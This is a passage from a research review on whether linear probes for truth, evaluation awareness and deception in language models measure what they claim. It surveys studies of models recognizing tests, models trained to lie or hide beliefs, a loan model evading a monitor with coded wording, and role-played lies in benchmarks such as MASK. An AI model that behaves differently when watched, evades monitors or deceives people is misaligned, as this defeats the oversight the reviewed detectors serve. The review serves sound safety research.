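A probe can classify statements accurately even if the model doesn't use the direction the probe has found. To test whether LLaMA-2 used it, Marks and Tegmark gave the model two labelled translations and a third to label "TRUE" or "FALSE". They then shifted the activations near the end of the third statement along the probe's direction. They scaled the shift so that adding it to the average activation for false statements would produce the same probe score as the average activation for true ones.

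To measure the effect, let D be the average probability of the answer "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". Without any shift, D takes the values D_true and D_false on true and false statements, and D* is its value on false statements after the shift. The normalized effect is then

(D* − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

If D_false is −0.8, D_true is 0.8 and the shift raises the value for false statements to 0.4, the effect is 1.2/1.6, or 0.75. An effect of 1 means the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it does true ones. For true statements, they subtracted the direction and measured the effect the same way.

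| Training data | Method | 13B, false to TRUE | 13B, true to FALSE | 70B, false to TRUE | 70B, true to FALSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger" | Difference of averages | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" | Difference of averages | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
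| "Likely" text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| "Likely" text | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The city directions strongly affected sentences about Spanish vocabulary, which is good evidence that they capture something general. But the "likely" direction, taken from text without any truth labels, also moved false statements most of the way to "TRUE" in both models. In the smaller model, it had a much larger effect than the direction from "larger" and "smaller" statements, even though probes trained on those statements classify translations very accurately.

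Marks and Tegmark suggest that the cause may be the 0.95 correlation between truth and probability in the translations. They ran the interventions on this dataset, where the two are hardest to tell apart. Repeating the interventions on negated translations would help, because the associated pairs make false statements there. A direction that works through association should then push the answers towards "FALSE", while one that simply favors "TRUE" should still push them towards "TRUE".

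The effect also depends on the method used to find the direction. With the difference of averages, the shift includes every difference between the average likely passage and the average unlikely one. Some of what it includes may affect the model's answer but be of little use for classifying statements. Logistic regression on the same text gave a direction with almost no effect in the smaller model.

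Marks and Tegmark also found that adding "smaller" statements to the training data made probes more accurate on translations but cut the direction's effect in the smaller model from 0.71 to 0.26 for false statements. They couldn't explain this result. A strong effect doesn't show that the direction represents truth rather than something correlated with it, so interventions need the same controls as classification tests. Marks and Tegmark concede that their simple, uncontroversial statements can't separate truth from being commonly believed or verifiable, as Levinstein and Herrmann had argued.

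### A direction that survives negation

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained why probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. They approximated the activation for a statement on a given topic as

a ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

where μ is the topic's average activation, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a general truth direction. The vector t_P also separates true from false, but it points the opposite way for negated statements. The product τ·p equals 1 exactly when the sentence would be true without its "not", so t_P fits what Marks and Tegmark called close association.

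The formula makes it possible to predict the failure. For affirmative statements, the average true activation minus the average false one is 2(t_G + t_P). For negated statements, it is 2(t_G − t_P). A difference-of-averages probe trained only on affirmative statements points along t_G + t_P, so for negated statements its average score for true minus its average score for false is proportional to

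(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

This is negative whenever t_P is the longer vector, and the probe then tends to rank false negated statements above true ones. A probe can therefore score below 50 per cent, as Levinstein and Herrmann found, even when its direction has a large component along general truth.

Bürger and colleagues estimated both vectors by least squares on all topics but one and tested them on the omitted topic. In LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, the general direction t_G separated true from false statements with an AUROC close to 1, whether the statements were affirmative or negated. The AUROC of t_P was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. They found the same two-dimensional structure in models from the Gemma, Mistral and LLaMA 2 families. The general direction also worked for German sentences and for statements joined by "and" or "or". A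 classifier built on these directions reached 94 per cent accuracy on both factual statements and lies that a model produced in longer scenarios.

This largely answers the objection about negation for models of that generation, but not the one about labels. Four of their six topics are subsets of Azaria and Mitchell's data, with false statements such as "Indium has the symbol As". Adding negations balances the association between indium and its symbol, but in almost every sentence what is true is also what textbooks contain and what educated people believe. The general direction could therefore represent truth, textbook content or educated belief.

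Detecting falsehood also differs from detecting deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open-source models and found that some reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. Even a perfect truth probe would not flag such statements.

### More plausible falsehoods

Negating a sentence changes its form but leaves the random substitutions in place. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) objected that sentences like "The zebra uses flying for locomotion" are unlike the errors language models make. They first repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiments and got nearly identical results. The average accuracy for the best layer of Llama 2-7b was again 83 per cent.

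Next, they replaced the random substitutions with plausible ones. They measured plausibility by perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to each successive token. For each true statement in the five table-based topics, they tried every other value of the property and computed the perplexity of the resulting sentence in the model under test. They kept a fact only if its true version was among the most plausible tenth of the candidates, as a sign that the model had learned it. They also required the false version to have a perplexity less than 1.1 times that of the true one.

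For Llama 2-7b, this left 1,570 of the original 5,472 statements on those topics. Probes trained on the original statements averaged 74 per cent on the new ones, compared with 83 per cent on the original versions of the same five topics. The drop varied a great deal by topic:

| Held-out topic | Original statements | More plausible falsehoods |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 92% | 89% |
| Inventions | 88% | 79% |
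| Elements | 70% | 68% |
| Animals | 79% | 58% |
| Companies | 87% | 78% |

The new animal set has only 116 statements, so its standard error is close to 5 points, and 58 per cent is barely distinguishable from guessing. Even so, one would expect the largest drop on animals, because many of the random substitutions were absurd. The filter had also removed facts the model probably didn't know, which should have made the task easier.

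The probes still averaged 74 per cent on the new data, where false statements are often more probable than true ones. A rule that calls probable sentences true would be unlikely to succeed there, so the probes used other information as well. Probes trained on the new statements averaged only slightly more, at 77 per cent. Implausible false statements seem to have inflated the original scores without fully accounting for them.

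### The model's own answers

Servedio and colleagues then replaced the templates with questions from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions. They asked each model every question ten times, had GPT-4o mini check the answers against the reference answer, and kept only the questions that the model answered correctly about half the time. They trained probes on answers to questions from all but one of the quiz websites in the collection and tested them on the remaining one. Average accuracy was at most 59 per cent for Llama 2-7b and 58 per cent for OPT-6.7b. Accuracy was similar or lower on datasets built the same way from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, and SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages.

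These probes were trained and tested on the same kind of material, so a change of style between training and testing can't explain the low scores. Servedio and colleagues concluded that the existing probes are inadequate for checking a model's answers in realistic use.

The questions became harder for the model as well as more realistic. The probes had previously been tested on statements like "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", but the model is unreliable on the new questions. A model that gives the right answer five times out of ten may have no settled answer for a probe to detect. Suppose it names the right river in five answers and the same wrong river in the other five. A probe that perfectly detected the model's confidence in each name would not favor either one. If the five wrong answers all named different rivers, the right one would stand out.

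The half-right rule removes a confound by keeping only questions that the model sometimes answers correctly and sometimes gets wrong. If the dataset included questions the model always answers correctly and others it always gets wrong, a probe could learn to recognize hard questions and label all their answers false. But the rule also selects for uncertainty, so the accuracy of 59 per cent reflects the combined effect of removing the confound, the greater difficulty and the freer wording.

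An older result suggests that freer wording is not the main cause. Azaria and Mitchell also tested their probes on 245 statements that OPT-6.7b wrote to continue true sentences, always choosing the most probable next word. Three people checked whether the statements were true. Without a half-right rule, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.76, and its accuracy was 71 per cent with a threshold set on 30 per cent of the statements. Servedio and colleagues reproduced this with slightly higher scores, but on their TriviaQA answers from the same model, probes averaged below 60 per cent accuracy even with a tuned threshold. The scores differ by more than ten points even though the model wrote the sentences in both sets.

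This comparison isn't decisive because it uses only 245 statements, their subjects differ from those of quiz questions, and they may contain confounds of their own. For instance, the judges labelled "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" false, though Azaria and Mitchell note that it is true in winter. A better test would have the model answer questions of varying difficulty, with equal numbers of true and false answers to each question, and report the probe's accuracy at each difficulty level. If the probe's accuracy were high for questions the model usually gets right, uncertainty would be the more likely explanation.

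*Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023), a study of how models behave when a prompt tells them to lie, used the opposite selection rule. It also started from Azaria and Mitchell's statements, but kept only those that LLaMA-2-7b-chat labelled correctly with a probability above 0.85, and tested the larger LLaMA-2-70b-chat on them. Ignorance is therefore an unlikely explanation for a wrong answer, but the results cover only facts that even a small model knows well. Classifying these statements would be a very different task for a probe from classifying half-right answers, even if both papers called the label "truth".

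### The same facts in unfamiliar wording

When a probe fails on a new dataset, the direction it learned may not apply there, or the activations may contain no usable signal. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, separated these possibilities by training a new probe for each altered version of a dataset. Each new probe is a ceiling probe, meaning that it is trained on part of the target data to show how well a probe of that kind can perform there. They altered statements by adding typing errors, negating them, rearranging them into the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, or translating them into French and Spanish. They compared the probes' AUROC with the average perplexity of the altered text.

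Probes on Llama 3.1 8B reached an AUROC of at least 0.96 on Azaria and Mitchell's original statements, but the AUROC fell as the wording became less familiar to the model. The same happened with three established benchmarks and in all four model families tested, with models ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The poor results of earlier transfer tests may therefore come partly from the activations, in which case no choice of probe training data would fully fix those results.

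Haller and colleagues take this as evidence that the models' knowledge is tied to the wording they saw in training. But the models may simply have had trouble understanding garbled or rearranged sentences, which would also explain the weaker truth information. When the models were asked directly whether each statement was true, their accuracy fell faster than that of the probes. In MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, the decline remained when Haller and colleagues used only questions the model had answered correctly. However, a correct answer to the standard wording doesn't guarantee that the model understands the altered one.

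Using larger models didn't clearly reduce the decline. Among the Llama 3.1 models, it may even have been steeper at larger sizes. Marks and Tegmark, by contrast, had found that probes on larger LLaMA-2 models transferred better between clean datasets. These findings are compatible, since a larger model can represent truth more uniformly across clean sentences and still lose more when the sentences are damaged. The newest family Haller and colleagues tested, Gemma 3, dates from 2025, and Servedio and colleagues used two much older models with about 7 billion parameters each. The exact scores from both studies may not carry over to the far more capable models of late 2026.

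## Do evaluation-awareness probes detect testing or the look of a test?

Evaluation awareness is a language model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use (deployment). A safety test is informative only if the model behaves the same way in deployment, and a model that recognizes the test might behave better than usual or hide a dangerous skill. Researchers can ask the model whether a prompt looks like a test, but asking suggests that it is one. Probes avoid this problem by reading the model's activations. However, they still need examples of both tests and ordinary use, which usually look different. Benchmark questions tend to have a fixed layout, often with lettered options, while users write loosely. Format is therefore a confound, much as close association was for truth probes.

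### Questions about being tested

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They came to rely on a training set of 203 questions, which they wrote with help from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?" They ran each question once with the answer "Yes" and once with the answer "No". The probe's direction is the difference between the average activations at the two answers. To score a new prompt, they projected each token's activation onto this direction and averaged the results.

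Nguyen and colleagues tested the probe on part of the Situational Awareness Dataset, a public collection that includes prompts typical of tests and prompts typical of users. It reached an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for a classifier using only prompt length, 0.598 for one counting special characters and 0.517 for a random direction. With its threshold fixed on this dataset, the probe also generalized better to other data than their five other probes did. The test prompts in that data came from benchmarks such as GSM8K (school maths problems), and the deployment prompts from sets such as WildChat (real conversations with ChatGPT). They concluded that the model represents the difference between testing and deployment, and that the probe wasn't simply exploiting spurious correlations.

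The evidence for the second conclusion is weak. Length and special characters are crude measures of format, and neither would reliably identify a multiple-choice question. Testing on several benchmarks doesn't help much if they all look like benchmarks. Nguyen and colleagues also chose the best of 80 layers using the same dataset on which they measured the 0.816, so that figure is somewhat inflated.

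They trained another probe on simple true-or-false factual questions, such as whether cells are the complex units of life, and it reached 0.795. This result is more troubling because a probe can evidently score almost as well on this dataset without any training examples about testing.

Nguyen and colleagues noticed that prompts classified as tests often had more structured or formatted elements. The probe also classified some real user requests as tests, such as one to find the three least common values in a list, because they resembled benchmark problems. Among four sets of prompts designed to test models for deception, the probe classified as tests 100 per cent of those about insider trading, 94 per cent of those about deliberate underperformance and 81 per cent of those involving role-play, but only 37 per cent of the fourth set. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the fourth set scored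 lower because its prompts are concise and resemble real situations. The control set contained short instructions, so the comparison can't show whether the probe responded to the artificiality of the scenarios or to their length and layout.

Later studies relied on the same material, so any confound in it carries over to them. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, followed the method in testing 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) used the 203 question pairs unchanged and tested on the same part of the Situational Awareness Dataset.

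### User requests in benchmark format

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated a prompt's format from its context, which is whether the prompt serves to test the model or to help a user. Combining the two gives four groups of prompts, or cells.

The two usual cells contain benchmark questions from MMLU, GSM8K and ARC, a set of school science questions, and user requests from the opening messages of ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. For the third cell, Devbunova selected user requests that suited a benchmark format and had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them as multiple-choice questions or word problems, without mentioning a test. For example, a request to explain why leaves change colour would become a question with four options. For the fourth cell, a test in conversational form, Devbunova used the first turn of each dialogue in MuTual,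 a benchmark for reasoning about conversations.

The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and the original user requests 113. To keep length from predicting the label, Devbunova divided the benchmark questions into 30 bins by length and drew an equal number of user requests for each bin, which left 1,076 prompts in each of these two cells. Devbunova did not match lengths in the other two cells, where the rewritten requests are slightly longer and the MuTual turns are shorter.

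Devbunova trained two logistic regression probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations at the last token of the prompt, one using only the two usual cells and the other using all four. The table gives the share of prompts each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24.

| Intended context | Format | Source | Trained on two cells | Trained on four cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Benchmark | MMLU, ARC, GSM8K | 98.8% | 98.5% |
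| Evaluation | Conversational | MuTual, first turn | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Deployment | Conversational | ShareGPT | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Deployment | Benchmark | ShareGPT, rewritten | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The probe classifies nearly all examples correctly in the two cells it was trained on and incorrectly in the other two, so its accuracy is 51 per cent if all four cells count equally. The other layers Devbunova reports gave almost the same false-positive rate on the rewritten requests, between 94.3 and 94.6 per cent. When DeepSeek-V3 instead put the user requests into formal, academic language but left them free-form, the probe classified almost none as evaluation, so it was responding to the template rather than the tone.

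In the two training cells, format agrees with the label on every example, so the probe could learn to predict the label from format alone. Its failure shows that a probe can score nearly perfectly on benchmark questions and user messages without using context. The failure doesn't show that the model lacks a representation of context, and Devbunova doesn't claim that it does. Nor does it directly refute Nguyen and colleagues, whose 203 questions have the same format with either answer.

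### A flaw that hid part of the effect

The false-positive rate of 94.5 per cent comes from a corrected dataset. In the first set of rewritten requests, DeepSeek-V3 sometimes included an answer with the question, for example by filling in an "Answer:" field. The probe classified only 55–70 per cent of the multiple-choice rewrites in that set as evaluation. After Devbunova removed the answers, the figure rose to 94–95 per cent. For multiple-choice rewrites that were also formal, it rose from 51–68 per cent to 88–91 per cent.

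One likely reason is that the probe reads only the last token. A prompt that ends with an answer leaves the model in a different state from one that ends with a list of options, and the benchmark questions used in training didn't include answers. The flaw made the probe look less dependent on format than it was. A researcher who hadn't inspected the rewrites might have taken the 30 to 45 per cent classified as deployment as evidence that the probe was partly detecting context.

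### Context or source?

Training on all four cells stopped the probe from relying on format alone, as the fall from 94.5 to 7.2 per cent shows. Devbunova also concludes that the probe learned the underlying context, but it may simply have learned to recognize ShareGPT requests, since every deployment prompt comes from ShareGPT and no evaluation prompt does. The subjects and phrasing of those requests can survive a change of format, so a probe that recognized them would get all four cells right.

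Devbunova tested this version on a held-out 20 per cent of the same cells, where source and label still match perfectly. The rewritten requests also have the same content as the conversational ones, so an ordinary split can put a request in the training set and its rewrite in the test set.

The MuTual cell's label is also debatable. The benchmark tests whether a model can follow a conversation, but the first turn alone is an opening remark with no task attached. Devbunova calls the cell an approximation. If nothing in such a remark indicates a test, the first probe's 0 per cent is arguably correct, and the second probe's 100 per cent suggests that that probe learned to recognize MuTual. The remarks are also shorter than the user requests, which would make them easier to pick out.

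Devbunova also ran both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests used in safety testing. Neither probe classified any of them as evaluation. This result is consistent with a probe that had learned the sources of its training data, but it could also come from a probe that detected whether the model represents a prompt as a test, because a harmful request can look exactly like something a malicious user would write.

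A stronger test would take benchmarks and user conversations from sources absent from the training data and present each in both formats. This would include rewriting benchmark questions as casual messages, since Devbunova changed the format in only one direction. Better deployment data would also help. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes collecting records of the institute's own use of Claude Code, a programming assistant, on real tasks. The institute's researchers can use these records to test whether a model detects something odd about the task or its software environment. They question the model directly rather than using probes.

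### The same prompts across many models

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied 37 open models in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, using datasets that included Devbunova's four cells. They first asked the models whether each of 500 recorded conversations came from a test. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for human judges. On Devbunova's prompts, the best score was 0.622, and several models that had done well on the conversations fell to about 0.5.

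One of these was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model Devbunova had probed. When asked directly, it was right on more than 90 per cent of the benchmark questions and on almost none of the user requests in benchmark format. It therefore made the same error as the two-cell probe. This supports Devbunova's main finding about format, but it can't resolve the doubts about source and labels because the prompts are the same.

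Nayan and colleagues also trained probes on ten Gemma models, using the method of Nguyen and colleagues, and tested them on the four cells. These probes weren't trained on the cells, so they couldn't have learned which source went with which label. At each model's best layer, the AUROC was between 0.63 and 0.75, so the probes may detect some signal beyond format. But averaged over all layers, it was between 0.46 and 0.60, with a mean across the ten models close to 0.5. Choosing the best of 25 to 47 layers by its score on the test data favours any layer where the probe's direction happens to match the labels, perhaps through length or subject matter. The transferred probes also did much worse than Devbunova's four-cell probe, which is another reason to suspect that Devbunova's probe benefited from its sources, although the models differ.

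Nayan and colleagues disagree with the more sceptical reading, arguing that the models' answers depend on format but their internal representation does not. Their main evidence comes from a logistic regression probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they trained on original prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset and tested on altered versions of held-out prompts.

| Version of the prompts | Accuracy of the model's answers | Probe's AUROC |
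|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.5% | 0.996 |
| Request for an answer in a set format added | 51.0% | 0.983 |
| Statement that the assistant is undergoing testing added | 42.7% | 0.991 |
| Same statement, plus a passage on how training changes models | 33.8% | 0.991 |

The alterations are too mild to support this conclusion. Each one adds the same text to test prompts and user prompts and leaves the original wording in place, so the probe can still use any difference in subject, layout or source between the two classes. Telling the model that it is being tested may well confuse its answers, but it doesn't remove a confound from the prompts. Nayan and colleagues also made a version with paraphrased prompts, which significantly lowered the accuracy of 13 out of 36 models. That version would have been a more demanding test of the probes, but their table of probe scores doesn't include it.

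Their attempt to break down a probe's direction in a smaller Gemma model points the other way. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found that most features that differed strongly between test and deployment prompts corresponded to formatting. They treat this result as exploratory, and it covers only one model.

Steering gives better evidence that such directions affect the model's output. When Nayan and colleagues added theirs at three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model labelled every deployment prompt in the Situational Awareness Dataset as a test. Random directions had no comparable effect. However, a direction for "looks like a benchmark" could have the same effect if the model uses that look to decide whether a prompt is a test.

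### Matched training pairs, unmatched test prompts

Another approach is to keep format out of the training data. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) trained probes on 16 pairs of prompts from earlier work. The prompts in each pair were identical except for wording such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They tested the probes on six models, using prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, and from WildChat. The AUROC at the best layer was above 0.7 for every model, but it fell below chance at several layers.

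Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that the two test sets differ in topic, style and length. They argue that the probe is unlikely to depend on these features because the training pairs hold them fixed. Matching the training pairs prevents the probe from learning format through a correlation in its training data. But if the model already associates evaluators with formal, structured prompts, the words "AI evaluator" may shift its activations toward those that such prompts produce. The probe could then separate MASK from WildChat by style. Ruling this out would require matching the test prompts as well.

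They also checked whether the probe's score for a prompt predicted signs of evaluation awareness in the model's output. The rank correlation never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value, and for four of the six models it was no stronger than the strongest correlation among random directions. This check is limited because all the prompts came from MASK and the models rarely mentioned being tested. However, adding the probe's direction to the activations made some models mention it more often. This suggests the direction is somehow connected to the concept of being tested, even if the probe's score on an ordinary prompt is a poor guide to the model's evaluation awareness.

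### When format is the model's own evidence

Format is more than a nuisance if a model uses it to recognize tests. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six small models to classify prompts as tests or real use and explain their reasoning. For models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, more than 90 per cent of the reasons concerned formatting or artificial details such as invented names. For models of around 12 billion, the share was about 60 per cent, and most of the remaining reasons involved recalling a known benchmark or inferring the prompt's purpose. Singh and Chaudhary note that the explanations may not reflect how the models reached their answers.

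Whether the rewritten user requests count as false positives therefore depends on what the probe is meant to detect. If it's meant to detect prompts that come from tests, they do. If it's meant to detect prompts that the model takes for tests, the labels should come from the model's reaction. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers when asked directly suggest that it would take most of these requests for tests, but asking is an imperfect guide because the model might not otherwise have assessed whether they were tests.

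*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* obtains such labels without asking the model. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its response whenever it recognizes a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. With no hint in the system prompt, the model added the symbol to 90.8 per cent of responses to MMLU, 7.7 per cent to WildChat and none to HarmBench. When the system prompt said that the interaction was an evaluation, the figure for HarmBench rose to 94.3 per cent. Labels based on the source dataset would have marked every HarmBench prompt as a recognized test in both conditions.

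The researchers then tried ten linear probes on this model, including one built from the 16 pairs that Heidari and colleagues used. None predicted the symbol reliably. The fine-tuning may be partly responsible, because the researchers fitted the probes to the original Qwen model, before it learned to use the symbol.

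## What happens when the labels themselves are in doubt, as with deception?

Format, length and close association are confounds, but the labels they correlate with are mostly sound, because facts such as which country a city is in are easy to check. It is much harder to establish whether a language model is deceiving someone, so a deception dataset may have poor label validity, meaning that its labels don't record the concept they name. Decorrelating the test set removes confounds but doesn't fix this problem.

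### One dataset with both faults

In one dataset, von Klinski and colleagues had models play characters, such as a flat-earther. This dataset has both problems. Every false answer comes after a system prompt that assigns a character, and every true one comes after the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." A probe could get every label right just by detecting the prompt. To remove this confound, the researchers made a second version in which the true and false answers both come after the character's prompt.

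The table gives the AUROC of three probes on Llama 3.3 70B. One is the team's own, and another comes from DolusChat, a large collection of truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompts. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) introduced the third, which reads the model's activations while it answers a follow-up question about whether it has just lied.

| Probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the character's prompt | Same, with the labels swapped |
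|---|---|---|---|
| Von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 0.024 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.099 |
| Did-you-lie | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.672 |

The did-you-lie probe seemed as good as the DolusChat probe until the confound was removed. But the scores in the first two columns depend on defining a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model asserts as an ordinary assistant. A lie could instead be defined as a statement that contradicts what the current character believes. Under that definition, the flat-earther who denies that the Earth is a globe is sincere, and the true answer inserted after that prompt is a lie. Every label in the second version swaps, so an AUROC of x becomes 1 − x and the ranking of the three probes reverses, although the text and the activations are the same. The first version then contains no lies, since both speakers say what they believe.

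Von Klinski and colleagues chose the assistant's beliefs as the standard because users see the same false content whatever the model's reason for producing it. That makes sense for a monitor of false content, but it is still a decision about what the label should mean, and researchers can't settle that by balancing the data.

Another of their tests has a confound, but its labels are sound. They asked models questions such as "What is 7+6?" and told them to put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke the instruction, and the wrong one, "[11]", followed it. All but one of the earlier probes had an AUROC between 0.03 and 0.39, so they mostly ranked the wrong answers as more truthful. Better training data fixed this, which was possible because the correct answers were not in dispute. The team's own probe, trained partly on prompts that demanded wrong answers, scored 1.000.

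### Why deceptive transcripts are hard to label

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have the examples needed to test a deception detector, which are transcripts that someone can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause false beliefs in others to bring about some outcome. Labelling a transcript as deceptive is therefore a claim about what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve. The transcript contains only the model's words, and at least three processes other than strategic deception can produce similar words.

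A model labelled deceptive may only have a conditioned response. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators without considering what they think, while a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably more like the opossum. A model trained to summarize loan applications is harder to classify. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. It learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor didn't catch. The model could be planning to conceal information, or it could just have a habit of harsher wording. To tell which, researchers would have to vary what the audience seems to believe and see whether the model's behaviour changes in response.

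The model may also be role-playing. In a widely used insider-trading scenario, it acts as a trading bot called Alpha and receives a tip that company policy forbids it to use. If it trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information. A denial would deceive the boss, but the boss is fictional, and the model may assume that the real user knows this.

Finally, the prompt may have changed what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. When they told it to "pretend" to be Qwen, this difficulty disappeared. A researcher who assumed Gemini still believed it was Gemini would label its answers as lies, though they may have been sincere.

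Experiments can partly separate these cases, but this is harder with models than with animals. Biologists can usually guess an animal's goals, such as food or safety, and infer its beliefs from its actions. A model's goals are uncertain, its beliefs shift with the prompt, and in a chat its only actions are further statements. Smith and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently validate a detector of strategic deception, though they don't claim that such a detector is impossible.

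A better detector can still score higher when some labels are wrong at random. If one label in ten were wrong, a perfect detector would score 90 per cent and one that is right 70 per cent of the time would score 66. But the errors Smith and colleagues describe are systematic, and these can put a worse detector ahead. Suppose that half of the transcripts labelled deceptive are role-play, and that a perfect detector of strategic deception gives those the same low score as the honest ones. Its AUROC would be 0.75, while a probe that only detected contradictions between the reply and the prompt could reach 1.

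### MASK, an established dataset with the same difficulty

MASK, the 2025 honesty benchmark whose prompts Heidari and colleagues used, gives models a reason to lie and checks whether they do. In one item, the system prompt makes the model a secret service agent guarding classified material beneath the White House. Only the agent knows that there has been an incident, and the President asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, and described itself snapping to attention and holding his gaze.

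MASK would label this reply dishonest because it contradicts a fact in the prompt. Smith and colleagues suspect the model was treating the prompt as a fiction-writing exercise. They asked several Google models whether such system prompts were likely to come up in real use. All except Gemma judged most parts of MASK much less plausible than a control set of prompts from real users.

That question may itself draw attention to the artificiality of the prompts, so they also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of the person most likely to write each one. It guessed AI safety researcher very often for the MASK prompts but rarely for the real ones. When they told the model it could stop role-playing, it almost always returned to its own identity. They concede that it may not have considered whether the scene was real until they asked.

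The MASK paper presents its benchmark as a measure of how readily a model lies, rather than as a source of labels for individual transcripts. The labels can correctly record whether a reply contradicts a stated fact without reliably indicating deceptive intent. At least one later study used MASK to evaluate deception detectors, but a dataset's popularity doesn't show that its labels suit that purpose.

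### Five ways around the problem

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds and find all of them useful but incomplete. One is to look for statements the model makes but believes to be false, whether or not it intends to mislead anyone. Such statements are easier to elicit, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes. A model can learn to output a wrong answer by reflex, and it is unclear how to label a fictional character's lines. This approach also misses deception through true but misleading statements, which Berger found in some models.

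Researchers can also take labels from a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before replying. If the model writes an explicit plan to deceive, the label is fairly secure. But a dataset labelled only in this way counts deceptive replies as honest whenever the model doesn't write about the deception, so a probe that only detects written talk of deception would get a perfect score on it. Future models may stop writing such plans down.

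Researchers use the term "model organism" for a model fine-tuned to hold a known belief and lie about it. Training directly changes what the model says, but researchers still need the same kinds of test as before to find out whether it also changed what the model believes. Asking the model won't help if it has learned to hide its belief. Smith and colleagues see more promise in beliefs that affect other behaviour, such as a belief about the user's gender.

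One advantage of studying deception in natural settings is that an agent's actions can contradict its words. However, natural cases also have more competing explanations. In 2025, Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that no current model deceived strategically in such settings. Von Klinski and colleagues cite an August 2026 incident report from the AI Security Institute as an example of models manipulating real people to advance their objectives. Natural cases may therefore be becoming available to study, though researchers would still have to work out why the model acted as it did.

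The last option is to train detectors on simple cases and hope they generalize. Smith and colleagues accept that this may work, but they object that nobody could tell whether it had worked without confirmed examples of strategic deception. They add that a developer would need evidence that the detector works before pausing a deployment because of an alarm.

### The case for detecting lies instead

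Researchers who build lie detectors can accept much of this critique and aim for the narrower target. Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of 72,863 replies from four models, is one example. As Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Geometry of Lies*, its definition says that a model lies when it asserts something it believes to be false. The model's belief is defined as whatever it consistently asserts when it has no pressure to lie. Researchers can check this for each statement without deciding what the model wanted to achieve. The definition still assumes that pressure changes what the model says but not what it believes, and the Gemini experiment challenges that assumption.

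Cooney and colleagues at the AI Security Institute tried to verify the models' beliefs directly. They found limited evidence that the model organisms in seven existing families believed the opposite of what they said, so they trained 13 new ones from two Qwen models. One kind believes that the user is female. When asked about this, it states the belief in its written reasoning but denies it in its reply. The researchers discarded any response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief.

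They also looked for the belief in tasks unlike those used in training, such as giving a French translation of a sentence whose grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The organisms built on the newer Qwen model acted on the gender they had been trained to assume in 78 per cent of such cases, and those built on the older one in 60 per cent. This is the kind of evidence Smith and colleagues called promising. It covers only lies that researchers can uncover in some other way because, as Cooney and colleagues point out, demonstrating a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection.

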